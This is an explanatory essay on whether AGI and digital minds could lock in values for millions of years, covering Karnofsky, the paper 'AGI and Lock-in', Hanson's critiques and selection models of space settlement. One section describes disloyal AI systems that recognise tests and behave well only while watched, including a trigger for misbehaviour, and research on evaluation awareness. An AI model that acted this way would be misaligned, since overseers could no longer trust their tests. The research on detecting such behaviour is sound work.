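# Whether AI-enabled space expansion would lock in values: "AGI and Lock-in" and the debate around it

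## Karnofsky's argument that digital people could make a society permanent

Emperors and dictators have often wanted to keep their societies unchanged, and elected governments have sometimes wanted to prevent their successors from changing a law or a right. None of them succeeded permanently. Several writers now argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could let a society keep its values and institutions for millions or even billions of years, and carry them to the other star systems it settles.

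This outcome is usually called lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case that it could happen. The paper defines lock-in as an event after which some important feature of the long-term future, such as who holds power or whether a certain right exists, is far less uncertain than before. In global value lock-in, all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to leave that set. Value drift, which is unintended change over time in what a person, an AI system or an institution aims at, works against this.

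AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. No system had reached that level by late 2026, but Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that AI agents at OpenAI were independently completing about 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

Someone can accept that a society could last so long and still think that this is unlikely or that it would be bad.

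Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out a short version of the case in 2021, in the "Most Important Century" series on his blog, Cold Takes. He thinks there is a good chance that this century's technologies will lead to a world where humans as we know them are no longer the main force in events. He also thinks there is a good chance that whatever takes over will build highly stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years, which, unlike the first claim, depends on lock-in.

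### From automated science to settlements around other stars

Karnofsky's argument begins with AI that does research. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he imagines an AI system or collection of systems that could carry out all the human activities that speed up science and technology. He calls it PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA could be narrower than AGI, since it would not have to match people at every task, and he thinks it would be enough for his argument.

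The number of human minds currently limits the pace of research, and that number grows slowly. PASTA systems could copy themselves, run at different speeds, and work on better and cheaper PASTA systems. More ideas would then lead to more researchers, who would have more ideas. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky suggests that progress one might expect over 100,000 years could take ten years, or one. These figures are illustrative, and the speed-up depends on the systems being cheap. It would not happen if running a single automated scientist for a year cost the output of the whole world economy. Karnofsky expects this problem to be manageable because training a modern AI system costs far more than running it afterwards, so anyone who could afford to train the first automated scientist could also afford to run many copies.

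He singles out digital people among the technologies that such a burst of research might produce. These are detailed computer simulations of people, living in virtual environments. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* introduces the idea with a football video game whose simulated player becomes more lifelike with each edition, until the player talks to reporters, plays with his children and pays his taxes just as the real man would.

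Nobody could build a digital person in 2021, and Karnofsky did not think neuroscience was close to making it possible. Someone would have to observe the brain in enough detail, write software that simulates whatever matters in it, run the software, and supply a virtual body and surroundings. He guessed that observing the brain was the hardest step and that the computers of 2021 might already have been powerful enough to run the software. He expected digital people within decades because AI could speed up the science, so without something like PASTA there is less reason to expect them soon.

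Karnofsky would count as a digital person any digital entity with moral standing and at least human-level abilities, though copied brains are the easiest case to picture. He also argues that accurate simulations of people would be conscious, but lock-in does not depend on this. Simulations that were not conscious would still believe they were, and they could still set out to settle the galaxy and preserve what they value. The stakes would be lower, because their own experiences would not matter morally.

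In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky argues that digital people could multiply by copying themselves and might outgrow the energy and metal of the solar system. They could settle other star systems much more easily than biological humans could, because they can live wherever computers run, and the galaxy has plenty of raw material, energy and room for computers. In the opening post of his series on Cold Takes, he uses the speed of a fast existing spacecraft to calculate that expansion to the outer edge of the galaxy would take about 1.4 billion years, which he regards as a large overestimate. He adds that whoever runs the expansion might decide who governs the settlements and what values they hold, and that this decision might stand for billions of years.

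Any step in this argument could fail. Karnofsky lists reasons why humanity and its descendants might never spread through the galaxy, including extinction and unsolvable problems with space travel, and he puts their combined probability above 50%. He was more confident that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, would arrive this century. In 2021 he put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Some forecasters now expect such AI much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

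### Five sources of change that technology could remove

Fast computers and spacecraft do not by themselves keep a society the same. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky asks what stopped past rulers from keeping their societies unchanged, and identifies five sources of change that technology could weaken or remove. He uses "lock-in" more narrowly than Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do, to mean that key facts about a society, such as who rules it or which religion dominates, stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years.

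Ageing and death are the most obvious of the five. Every ruler dies, and a lot changes even when power passes to children or allies, which happens many times over a very long period. Digital people need not age or die, so the same group could hold the same territory without ever passing it on. Advanced medicine might make this possible for biological humans too. Rulers who never died could still change their minds, though.

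Karnofsky thinks a good deal of historical change has come from one generation replacing another, which shifts values and the balance of power. This turnover could end if nobody died and the economy were extremely productive, because the population could soon reach the largest size that its territory can support. There would then be little room for newcomers, and any later change in who lives there could be small and deliberate.

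Rulers have also failed because they could neither see nor direct most of what happened in their countries. Technology has already extended their reach, and Karnofsky expects an explosion of new technology to extend it much further. Digital people would extend it furthest, because whoever controlled the server running their virtual environment could monitor and alter everything in it. Leaders could even copy themselves to do the watching and enforcing, so they would not have to rely on officials who might become disloyal.

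Natural events, such as changes in climate or shortages of resources, have disrupted societies. Better technology would reduce the harm from such events for anyone. Digital people would also be less vulnerable to them because they need few resources, and Karnofsky thinks they could avoid running short for billions of years.

His fifth source of change is the search for improvement. Most governments today do not aim to keep everything as it is, and elected officials see themselves as answerable to people whose lives they are trying to improve. Karnofsky expects improvement to slow eventually as a society approaches technological maturity, the point at which people have invented all major technologies. By then the society would have far more control over the world, and some government might decide to keep things as they are. This seems the least secure of his five claims, because technology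 can do something about death or drought but cannot guarantee that people will run out of improvements they want to make.

Karnofsky accepts that a government able to make its society permanent might choose not to, but argues that a society that rejects lock-in can still choose it later, and that favouring it for even a few years may make the choice permanent. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of choosing lock-in were 1% per century. The chance that a society had done so within 100 centuries would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and within 500 centuries it would be more than 99%. Since digital people could run much faster than humans, they could experience a great deal of time before 2100. This reasoning assumes that the chance per century never dwindles towards zero. If a society grew steadily more attached to openness, or built good safeguards against lock-in, that chance might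 shrink fast enough that the total never came near certainty.

Competition between societies is a further source of change, and one that Karnofsky thinks technology is much less likely to remove.

### A virtual environment that resets itself

Karnofsky's most concrete example is a virtual environment with software that undoes unwanted changes. A community of digital people forms its own government, either with the consent of the government it lived under or by overpowering it. The new government turns authoritarian and repeals basic human rights. Its head wants to stay in power forever, or wants a favoured ideology to do so. The head gains access to the environment's source code and reprograms it, or uses robots to alter the server physically, so that certain features of the society can no longer change. For instance, if the person in power were about to lose office, the software would block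 the action responsible or return the environment to an earlier state.

The reset can cover the inhabitants as well as their surroundings, which would make it more effective than any secret police. An ordinary dictatorship relies on enforcers who can defect, and people who remember a failed uprising can learn from it when they plan the next one. After a reset to last year's state, the citizens would not remember having rebelled, and the regime would not have needed guards to stay loyal.

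Someone outside could still destroy the server, hack it or otherwise alter it. Karnofsky responds that after a long period of space settlement, the server might be light-years from anyone who would want to interfere. Random faults inside the machine are another threat. For these he relies on informal notes by the physicist Riedel about keeping several copies of everything important and using them to undo errors.

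The thought experiment supports the claim that a permanent society is possible, but it provides little evidence about how likely one is. It also leaves out the practical difficulty of defining what must stay the same. Software can easily check who holds an office, but it can check whether a religion is still dominant, or whether people are still free, only if someone has defined those things in advance. A society could keep meeting the definition while changing in ways its founders would have hated.

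Karnofsky finds lock-in frightening by default, but he allows that it could also do good, by keeping any dictator from gaining power or permanently protecting certain human rights. He has in mind a civilisation that is already fair, prosperous and committed to freedom, and has patiently built up wisdom that people today lack. He warns that using lock-in hastily, or spreading through the galaxy too quickly, could create a huge and badly dysfunctional world.

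The first rules for digital people would therefore matter a great deal. In a deliberately optimistic story in the *Digital People FAQ*, the law gives digital people full rights, and server owners may not significantly change their environment without their consent. Karnofsky contrasts this with a rule that lets server owners run whatever they want. That rule would give the owners the power to reset a society.

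### The most important century with and without lock-in

Karnofsky considered lock-in one of the weakest points of the series. He called his original treatment "pretty hand-wavy", acknowledged that no in-depth technical report supported it, and noted a critique on the blog Overcoming Bias. After adding the arguments about the five sources of change, he was still "far from confident in the thinking here".

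He therefore asks how much of his case would remain if lock-in were impossible. In the scenario he considers, PASTA arrives this century, science and technology advance rapidly, and digital people, or perhaps misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend), come to run the world. Nothing about this world is permanent, and billions of years of unpredictable change follow. He thinks this could still be the most important century for humanity, because it would be the last chance to shape the handover from humans to something very unlike them. He adds that some past century, perhaps one when humans were starting to emerge, may have been the most important for chimpanzees.

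In an appendix on Cold Takes, he gives rough odds for both versions. If something like PASTA arrives this century, he sees at least a 50% chance that the century is the most important for humanity because of the handover, and at least a 25% chance that it is the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy, which would require enough lock-in before 2100. Multiplying these by his two-thirds forecast for transformative AI this century gives roughly one in three and one in six. He did not mean the numbers to be precise, but judging by them, he seems to have considered lock-in this century a serious possibility, though considerably less likely than not.

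The version without lock-in is easier to defend, but its conclusion is weaker than it may seem. A last chance to influence the handover matters for the far future only if the influence lasts. If everything stays open to change for billions of years, later events could erase the effects of most of what people do now, apart from irreversible outcomes such as extinction. Karnofsky does argue that the first digital people, and the virtual conditions they start in, could be crucial in a lasting way, because digital people would multiply and work too fast for biological humans to keep up. This claim is weaker than lock-in, but it still requires the influence to persist, and that needs its own argument.

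## How "AGI and Lock-in" says values could last for millions of years

Karnofsky claimed that a society could become permanent, but he had no in-depth report to support the claim. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) provided one the following year. Parts of it began as an unfinished report that Riedel wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. Finnveden was the lead author and did most of the work at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, while Shulman contributed many of the ideas. *Value lock-in notes* (Riedel, 2021) had already argued that stable, goal-directed AGI could make its own goals permanent.

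"AGI and Lock-in" defines lock-in as an important feature of the long-term future becoming far less uncertain. It measures that uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats the weather and the DNA of future people as random. Even human extinction would count as lock-in under this definition.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord instead defines lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues reject this definition because it requires deciding whose options count, which is hard if a society has created beings that do not want the change in question. For example, guards built to dislike elections might be physically able to restore them but never do so. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their own definition does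 not distinguish a ruler's rash decision to impose his current opinions from the settled views of a society that has reflected for a long time and is still open to changing its mind.

"AGI and Lock-in" makes three claims about what would be feasible if AGI existed. First, people could store detailed values far into the future without losing any information. Second, with enough investment, they could build AI-run institutions that would very probably pursue those values faithfully until something outside stopped them. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions. The paper allows that AI with the right stabilising features might take some time to develop after AGI arrives.

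### Storing values without loss

Karnofsky's self-resetting virtual environment would need someone to define in advance what must stay the same. Finnveden and colleagues would partly avoid this difficulty by storing minds. The Bible still influences the world, but its writers recorded too little of their thinking for anyone to know how they would resolve a moral dilemma created by a new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was a whole-brain emulation (a working digital copy of a human brain) or a new AI system that had discussed difficult cases at length with an institution's founders. The founders could use it to preserve a commitment to democratic decisions, a ban on certain weapons or reverence for a particular religion.

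Digital error correction would protect the stored mind by storing or computing data redundantly to find and undo random faults. The simplest method is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy has a 1% chance of failing in any year, that copies fail independently, and that someone repairs the damaged ones every year. With three copies, the majority fails if at least two fail in the same year. The chance of this is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, so it would happen about 3 times in 10,000 years. With 15 copies, at least eight would have to fail in the same year. The chance of that is about 6 in 10 trillion, or about 0.06% over a billion years.

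Real hardware is far more reliable. In the comments on Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's forum post *AGI and lock-in*, a reader asked how much extra storage would keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. The estimate in the reply was based on an error rate for computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, and on the assumption that the machine resets every bit each day to match the majority of its copies. A single unprotected bit would have a 0.4% chance of surviving the billion years unchanged. Three copies of each bit would still leave about a million errors in the petabyte, but five would keep all of it intact with a probability of about 99.99%. Storing five copies at each of five sites, in case an earthquake or a careless deletion destroyed one site, would bring the total to 25 petabytes. Protecting all of a society's data this way would be a heavy burden,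 but the society might need to protect only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers.

Errors can also build up during long computations. The institution could run each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. To keep the error rate constant as the number of operations *w* grows, redundant hardware has to grow only in proportion to log(*w*). Going from a million operations to a trillion would double the redundant hardware.

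These calculations assume that the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits the building, a flaw in software that every site uses, or an order from someone with access to all the sites could ruin every copy at once, however many there were. If such an event happened once in a million years on average, it would be more than a million times as likely in any given year as eight of 15 copies failing independently.

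"AGI and Lock-in" describes spreading the copies across the Earth, and eventually across space, so that only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all. It cites Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of surviving it for a million years, so an AI civilisation would have to be much hardier than ours. Finnveden and colleagues expect it would be, because biological diseases could not infect machines. Asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their global damage by blocking sunlight for years, which would not stop machines running on nuclear power.

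### Goals that change through learning

AI systems might stop acting on their original values even if those values were stored perfectly. Systems running an institution have to learn new facts and adjust their rules of thumb. If their goals were separate from the rest of their thinking, as in an explicit formula for scoring outcomes, learning would not change those goals. But humans seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and new experiences sometimes change what they want. AGI might work the same way. Error correction would not detect such a change, because the hardware would be working perfectly.

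The most thorough remedy is to consult a fresh copy of an AI system or brain emulation that holds the founding values. The institution could start one when a novel or high-stakes question arises, and tell it only what it needs to know to judge the case. How the case is explained might influence the answer, so the institution could brief several copies differently and have them discuss the case.

Routine work would need safeguards that use fewer resources. The institution could frequently reset AI systems whose jobs do not require a long memory. It could not do this with an AI researcher that has to think about one subject for years, but copies that had spent much less time on the subject could check every new idea or design. These copies might not fully understand the work, but they could still block anything catastrophic. To remove random drift, many systems with slightly different backgrounds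 could judge a question independently and follow the majority.

A majority vote does not help if every system makes the same mistake. One commenter on the forum post imagined a civilisation devoted to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument for a method that supposedly produces twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The method actually produces something else, but the argument exploits a reasoning flaw common among the civilisation's AI systems, so fresh copies could be fooled too. Finnveden and colleagues broadly agreed in their reply, and thought that repeating the reasoning under many different conditions would help. They said that how reliable such reasoning could become remains an open question for any civilisation that wants to keep thinking about its values.

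An institution could also refuse to think about anything that might change its goals. It could keep its AI systems away from unsettling arguments, halt progress in philosophy or, at the extreme, halt all technological and social change. Stagnation would remove most of the need to learn, but the institution might then be unable to leave Earth before the sun destroys it. If careful moral thinking would lead everyone to similar conclusions, refusing to do it might be the only way to preserve many different sets of values. The commenter doubted that anyone could build a filter that would catch every misleading argument, and thought it matters little that lock-in is feasible if the only feasible method wastes 99% of the universe's potential value. This is a good reason to doubt that a thoughtful society would choose lock-in, but it applies less to a regime that cares only about preserving itself.

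Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift. Treating AI systems in these ways could also wrong them if their interests matter morally.

### An easier alignment problem

These safeguards require AI systems that share the institution's goals. Building such systems is called the alignment problem, which nobody has solved. "AGI and Lock-in" argues that lock-in requires solving only an easier version. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to align systems far more intelligent than their makers. A dominant institution, meaning one with uncontested military and economic power and loyal AI systems, could ban unaligned rivals. Its own AI would then not have to outperform them, so it could use slow and expensive alignment methods. The systems' values also would not have to match the founders' exactly. One imperfect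 handover to AI might preserve the founders' values better than repeated imperfect handovers between human generations.

But the institution can ban rivals only after it has become dominant. Until then, its founders may need AI that is both loyal and good enough to compete. "AGI and Lock-in" acknowledges that if people deploy AGI widely before solving alignment, there may be no time to solve it later. The paper says misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world in that case.

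Much also depends on testing AI systems in simulated crises and other important situations. A disloyal system that recognised a simulation could behave well until it was over. "AGI and Lock-in" argues that the testers would usually be at least as capable as the system, so they could spot clues that would give a test away and design tests that left the system unsure. Some situations would still be hard to simulate. For instance, testers may be unable to factor a huge number, but a disloyal system shown the factors could easily check them and take them as a signal to misbehave. The institution could supervise its systems closely when something this unusual appeared, or inspect their internal computations.

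Developers today struggle to design tests that their models do not recognise. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic called this an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models' scores for ranking tests above real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The newest model in each closed-source family did best.

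*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

A model may recognise a test without acting on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Finnveden and colleagues had suggested a similar technique,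 in which testers would alter a system's beliefs directly to see what it would do if it thought the situation was real. The recent evidence is a strong reason not to rely on behavioural tests alone, but a weaker reason to doubt that an institution could test its systems reliably if it could examine their internals and spend centuries improving its methods.

### The cost of watching everyone

Past governments fell to invasions and rebellions, or changed when their leaders died. It is unclear how much these deaths mattered. "AGI and Lock-in" cites Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but also an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, ending ageing would do little by itself to make a regime permanent,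 and the loyalty of those who serve it would matter much more.

Loyal AI systems could run a dominant institution's army, power stations and administration, so it would not need anyone else's cooperation. Human strikes and mutinies would no longer threaten it. Its opponents would have to attack it, and it could prevent this by assigning an AI system to watch each person constantly. "AGI and Lock-in" says such surveillance would be far more than stability requires, but would take only a small fraction of a future society's productive capacity.

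Using AI to watch everyone all the time would have been unaffordable when the paper was written. "AGI and Lock-in" estimates that eight A100 chips, which together probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, watching one person all year would cost $87,600, and watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion, several times the output of the world economy. The chips that existed could also run only a few million such systems. The argument therefore depends on computing becoming much cheaper, the world becoming much richer, or both.

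"AGI and Lock-in" expects AGI to help with both, and cites estimates that the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Prices would have to fall 700-fold to bring the cost down to $1 trillion a year, about 1% of current world output. This would take about 11 years at the fastest of these rates and 37 at the slowest. The trend may not last, because current chip designs are approaching physical limits, but an institution planning for millions of years could wait a long time if it could stay in power by other means in the meantime.

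This estimate covers only humans. The institution would also have to watch any AI systems that were not loyal, and its watchers might not understand what a more capable system was doing. It might therefore have to ban any AI more capable than its own.

The institution might also manage with much less surveillance. "AGI and Lock-in" suggests that it may be enough to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for parts of space that the institution does not control. People could still vote to change the system if the institution's goals allowed it. The paper's main uncertainty is about cybersecurity, since a hack could do more damage when power is so centralised.

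### Whether anyone would choose it

"AGI and Lock-in" discusses the likelihood of lock-in only briefly. Like Karnofsky, the paper argues that a society with a small but steady chance of entering a stable state, one it will never leave, will almost certainly enter one eventually.

The yearly chance of entering a stable state need not be exactly constant, but it must not shrink too quickly. If it began at 0.01% and halved every 5,000 years, the total chance of ever entering one would never rise above about 51%. "AGI and Lock-in" replies that if many stable states are reasonably likely now and later become permanently very unlikely, the society has already stabilised in at least a minimal way. This is a fair point, but it makes the conclusion much weaker, because a society that had permanently ruled out tyranny and left everything else open would count as partly stable. The argument also does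 not show which stable state a society would enter, and extinction is one of them.

Some people would certainly want stability. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every god except Aten, but the traditional religion gradually returned after his death. Many groups today might agree to rule out certain weapons permanently. AGI could also speed up technological and political change so much that human leaders would need a far more stable world to stay safe during their own lifetimes. They would not have to make it permanent at once, because an institution built to last a few decades could use that time to make itself last for centuries.

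"AGI and Lock-in" suggests that getting powerful groups to agree would be a larger obstacle than the economic cost. Groups with different values might overcome that disagreement by jointly designing AI systems to enforce a compromise. In the forum discussion, Finnveden and colleagues accepted that competition between several powers could in practice prevent lock-in.

"AGI and Lock-in" says that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, but that some stability might be necessary to protect basic human rights or to prevent such a catastrophe. It does not argue that lock-in would be good in general, but it finds some promise in an institution that could be changed only through a few approved processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

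### How confident the authors are

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing values and surviving threats solid. They are somewhat less certain that AI systems would remain faithful to those values, because they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

"AGI and Lock-in" argues with particular confidence that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up economic growth and technological progress. Few people would want to live in such a society, and the paper expresses less confidence about a civilisation that keeps learning and growing. Lasting for billions or trillions of years would also require space travel, and the civilisation might face unforeseen physical events or meet aliens. The paper gives at least a 20% probability that a trillion-year society is feasible, and considers it more likely than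 not if alien civilisations are set aside.

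## The case that values would keep changing or be settled by competition

Finnveden and colleagues contrast their view of the future with four others. Humanity might go extinct within a million years. Natural selection might drive intelligent life to spread among the stars and evolve towards reproductive fitness. Moral reflection might lead all intelligent beings to the same goal, such as making every creature as happy as possible. Or the future might stay so unpredictable that nobody could ever foresee what intelligent beings would do over the next thousand years.

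"AGI and Lock-in" describes permanent unpredictability as unlikely, but accepts that someone could reasonably argue that any of the other three outcomes is probable. It claims that a civilisation could stabilise itself in many different forms, so a sceptic can grant that the technology would work and still expect evolution or moral argument to decide what happens.

### Things that outlive people and still change

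The economist Robin Hanson doubts that minds would keep their values just because they stopped dying. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in his book *What We Owe the Future* that AGI could preserve its makers' values indefinitely, since it could copy itself exactly and move to new hardware. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson replies that firms, clubs, cities and nations are also roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that people's values change within a single lifetime, and that software changes and "consistently rots" even though it does not die. He also sees good reasons to doubt that AGI would hold its values in a separate module that learning could not affect.

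Finnveden and colleagues' proposal does not need such a module, because it relies on resets and fresh copies of the original mind. This answers most of Hanson's examples. A firm, for instance, changes partly because its founders leave and their successors want other things. An institution that had stored a copy of its founder could bring the founder back, unaged, every day to overrule the current board.

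A program stored on a disk since 1990 may be intact but useless, because the machines and other programs it relied on have changed. A fresh copy of a founder could become outdated in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that if the world had changed greatly, the copy might have to learn a lot before it could judge anything. The concepts that define its goals might also stop fitting the world. For instance, a founder who wanted to protect the family might wake in a society of digital people who copy themselves at will, where it is unclear what counts as a family.

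They suggest some ways to tell drift from ordinary learning. An institution could suspect drift if a mind's conclusions depended on the order in which it heard the arguments. It could also give a less-informed copy of the mind a fair summary of the new reasoning, and check whether the copy was confident that the reasoning broke a rule it never wanted broken. But this second test might flag moral progress as well as corruption, since a slaveholder from 1750 might well conclude that something had corrupted the later generations who rejected slavery.

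Resets and fresh copies therefore work best as a response to Hanson's argument when an institution treats its founders' judgement as final. An institution that wants to keep learning has to decide which changes to accept, and those decisions could cause its values to drift.

### Rivalry between societies

On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued against Karnofsky that a government whose values never drifted could still lose a war. As Karnofsky summarises the critique, complete control at home does not protect a government from attack, so rivalry could keep the world changing. He also reads Hanson as predicting that rivalry would lead the population to grow until nearly everyone had to work constantly just to survive.

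Cheap copying could produce this result. Suppose a digital worker costs $1 an hour to run and earns $5. Anyone who runs another copy makes $4 an hour, so the copies multiply until the wage falls close to $1. Hanson explored such a world in *The Age of Em*, his book about brain emulations, or "ems". In a passage quoted by Econlib (2016), he points out that almost all humans lived on near-subsistence wages until a few hundred years ago. He adds that poor ems would spend much of their time working but need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness. Econlib's reviewer thinks he greatly overstates how good their lives would be.

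A society that disliked this outcome could set a minimum wage. According to Gizmodo, Hanson accepts that this could raise wages but warns that it could make the society less competitive, and that employers would try to evade the law by running hidden copies. A society can keep values that make it less competitive only if it can withstand falling behind.

Karnofsky accepts that competition might last, but he sees three ways it might end. One power could pull far ahead, since automating science a few months before anyone else could amount to a lead of several centuries. The major powers might foresee this and agree to divide the galaxy, promising never to enter each other's territory. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack, which would protect their owners even without an agreement. These could also work together. If attack were possible but risky and expensive, for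 example, powers might choose to leave each other alone.

The chance of a decisive lead depends on how suddenly AI improves. Hanson thinks that, of the scenarios MacAskill offers, only "foom" comes close to producing a permanent takeover. In foom, a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity combined, and Hanson is sceptical of such scenarios. A treaty would not require such a sudden jump, but it would have to last as long as the societies it protected. It would also let each power fix different values in its own region, so values across the galaxy could be stable without being uniform.

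Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivalry might continue but stop favouring some values over others. In the past, new technologies have changed which values had an advantage. Farming brought people into larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Technological maturity would end such changes. If loyal AI systems also worked equally well for any goal, a society devoted to art could build factories and armies as efficiently as one devoted to conquest. At some point, though, the society devoted to art would want to spend its resources on art, while its rival could keep spending its own on weapons.

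### An outcome that nobody chose

Karnofsky describes three kinds of long-run future. Governments might be free to lock in whatever features they choose. Competition might instead persist, with the predictable result that the most ambitious, hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings populate most of the galaxy and do little except strive for resources. Or the future might remain open, with important events that nobody could predict.

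A future shaped by competition could last as long as a tyranny, even if nobody wanted it. Every society might dislike where competition was leading and still go along, because any society that refused would fall behind the others. Hanson distinguishes this decentralised competition, which makes the fittest values the most common, from a power that takes over the world and imposes its values. He quotes MacAskill's warning that under complete laissez-faire, cultural evolution would dictate how the future goes.

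"AGI and Lock-in" gives an example of lock-in that involves no ruler. Many independent groups send settlers in different directions until global coordination becomes permanently infeasible, though nobody has decided how to run the galaxy. People might not notice when they lose the chance to prevent this.

An open future might need protection too. Karnofsky suggests that people could preserve it by blocking the other two outcomes and enforcing some diversity or even randomness. Those safeguards would have to last, and Hanson fears that any authority strong enough to limit competition could lock in values itself.

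### Selection at the frontier

Expansion into space could intensify competition. Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a wave of settlement through nearly empty space dotted with "oases", such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and launches more seeds, many of which may perish on the way. In the model, the first to arrive at an oasis keeps it, because Hanson thinks property rights would be especially hard to enforce against settlers travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

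Each colony has to decide how long to grow before it launches seeds. Let *R* be the resources it has by then, *C* the resources needed for each seed, and *A* the number of seeds it must launch, on average, for one to survive the journey. The colony can expect *G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*) surviving seeds. If *A* is 1,000, a colony that waits until it has the resources for 2,000 seeds can expect two survivors. One that launches as soon as it has enough for 1,000 can expect only one, but that seed sets out sooner. Over many generations, the descendants of the early launchers pull ahead and take the empty stars. Colonies that launch too early, with *G* below 1, die out. *G* therefore settles at 1 at the leading edge, and the settlers there travel at the highest average speed they can sustain.

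Even if the first settlers don't value speed for its own sake, others will reach the next stars before those who pause to build something beautiful. Settlers who put almost everything they have into further expansion could therefore end up occupying the frontier.

Hanson does not claim that this must happen. It requires that settlers' values vary or can change, that their colonies have enough autonomy to act on those values, and that the process continues long enough for selection to dominate. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A civilisation that gave every expedition the same unchanging values would remove the variation that selection depends on.

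Shulman argued in 2012 that selection might have little effect even if settlers' values varied. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, but they put this off and expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they can.

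The Eudaimonians' probes would need extra instructions telling them what to do later. But any probe able to found a colony would already carry so much data and machinery that Shulman thought the extra instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years. Chance differences, such as meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars, would matter far more.

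Because the universe is expanding, settlers could reach only galaxies within a few billion light-years. The race to settle them would end before such a small handicap could add up, although any handicap would eventually prove decisive if the race could go on forever. The Eudaimonians could also burn resources to expand faster while the extra speed won them territory, and stop when few unclaimed stars remained.

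The effect of selection also depends on the number of generations. Sandberg (2018) notes in *Space races* that settlers in Hanson's model travel short distances, which gives selection many generations to act. In an earlier model that Sandberg helped develop, a civilisation sends probes directly to every reachable galaxy, and those probes then send others to the stars around them. Crossing a billion light-years in hops of 10 light-years would take 100 million generations, whereas a direct launch would take one. Sandberg cautions that this model was not designed to maximise speed, so internal competition might still push settlers towards a different strategy.

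Shulman's argument is convincing about speed, but it requires the Eudaimonians to act like Locusts for billions of years and then stop. One commenter said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. The argument depends on preventing drift, because selection would favour any probes that lost their later instructions and went on expanding. The Eudaimonians would also gain little if they had to use everything they captured to defend it.

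### Government across light-years

No government could run distant settlements the way governments run countries today. A message to Mars takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes each way. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* argues that delays like this already rule out ordinary government from a single capital, because the facts may change before instructions arrive. Settlements would have to make their own decisions and stay connected through shared standards and procedures. Settlers at the star nearest the sun, more than four light-years away, would wait over eight years for a reply from Earth, and those on the far side of the galaxy would wait more than 100,000 years.

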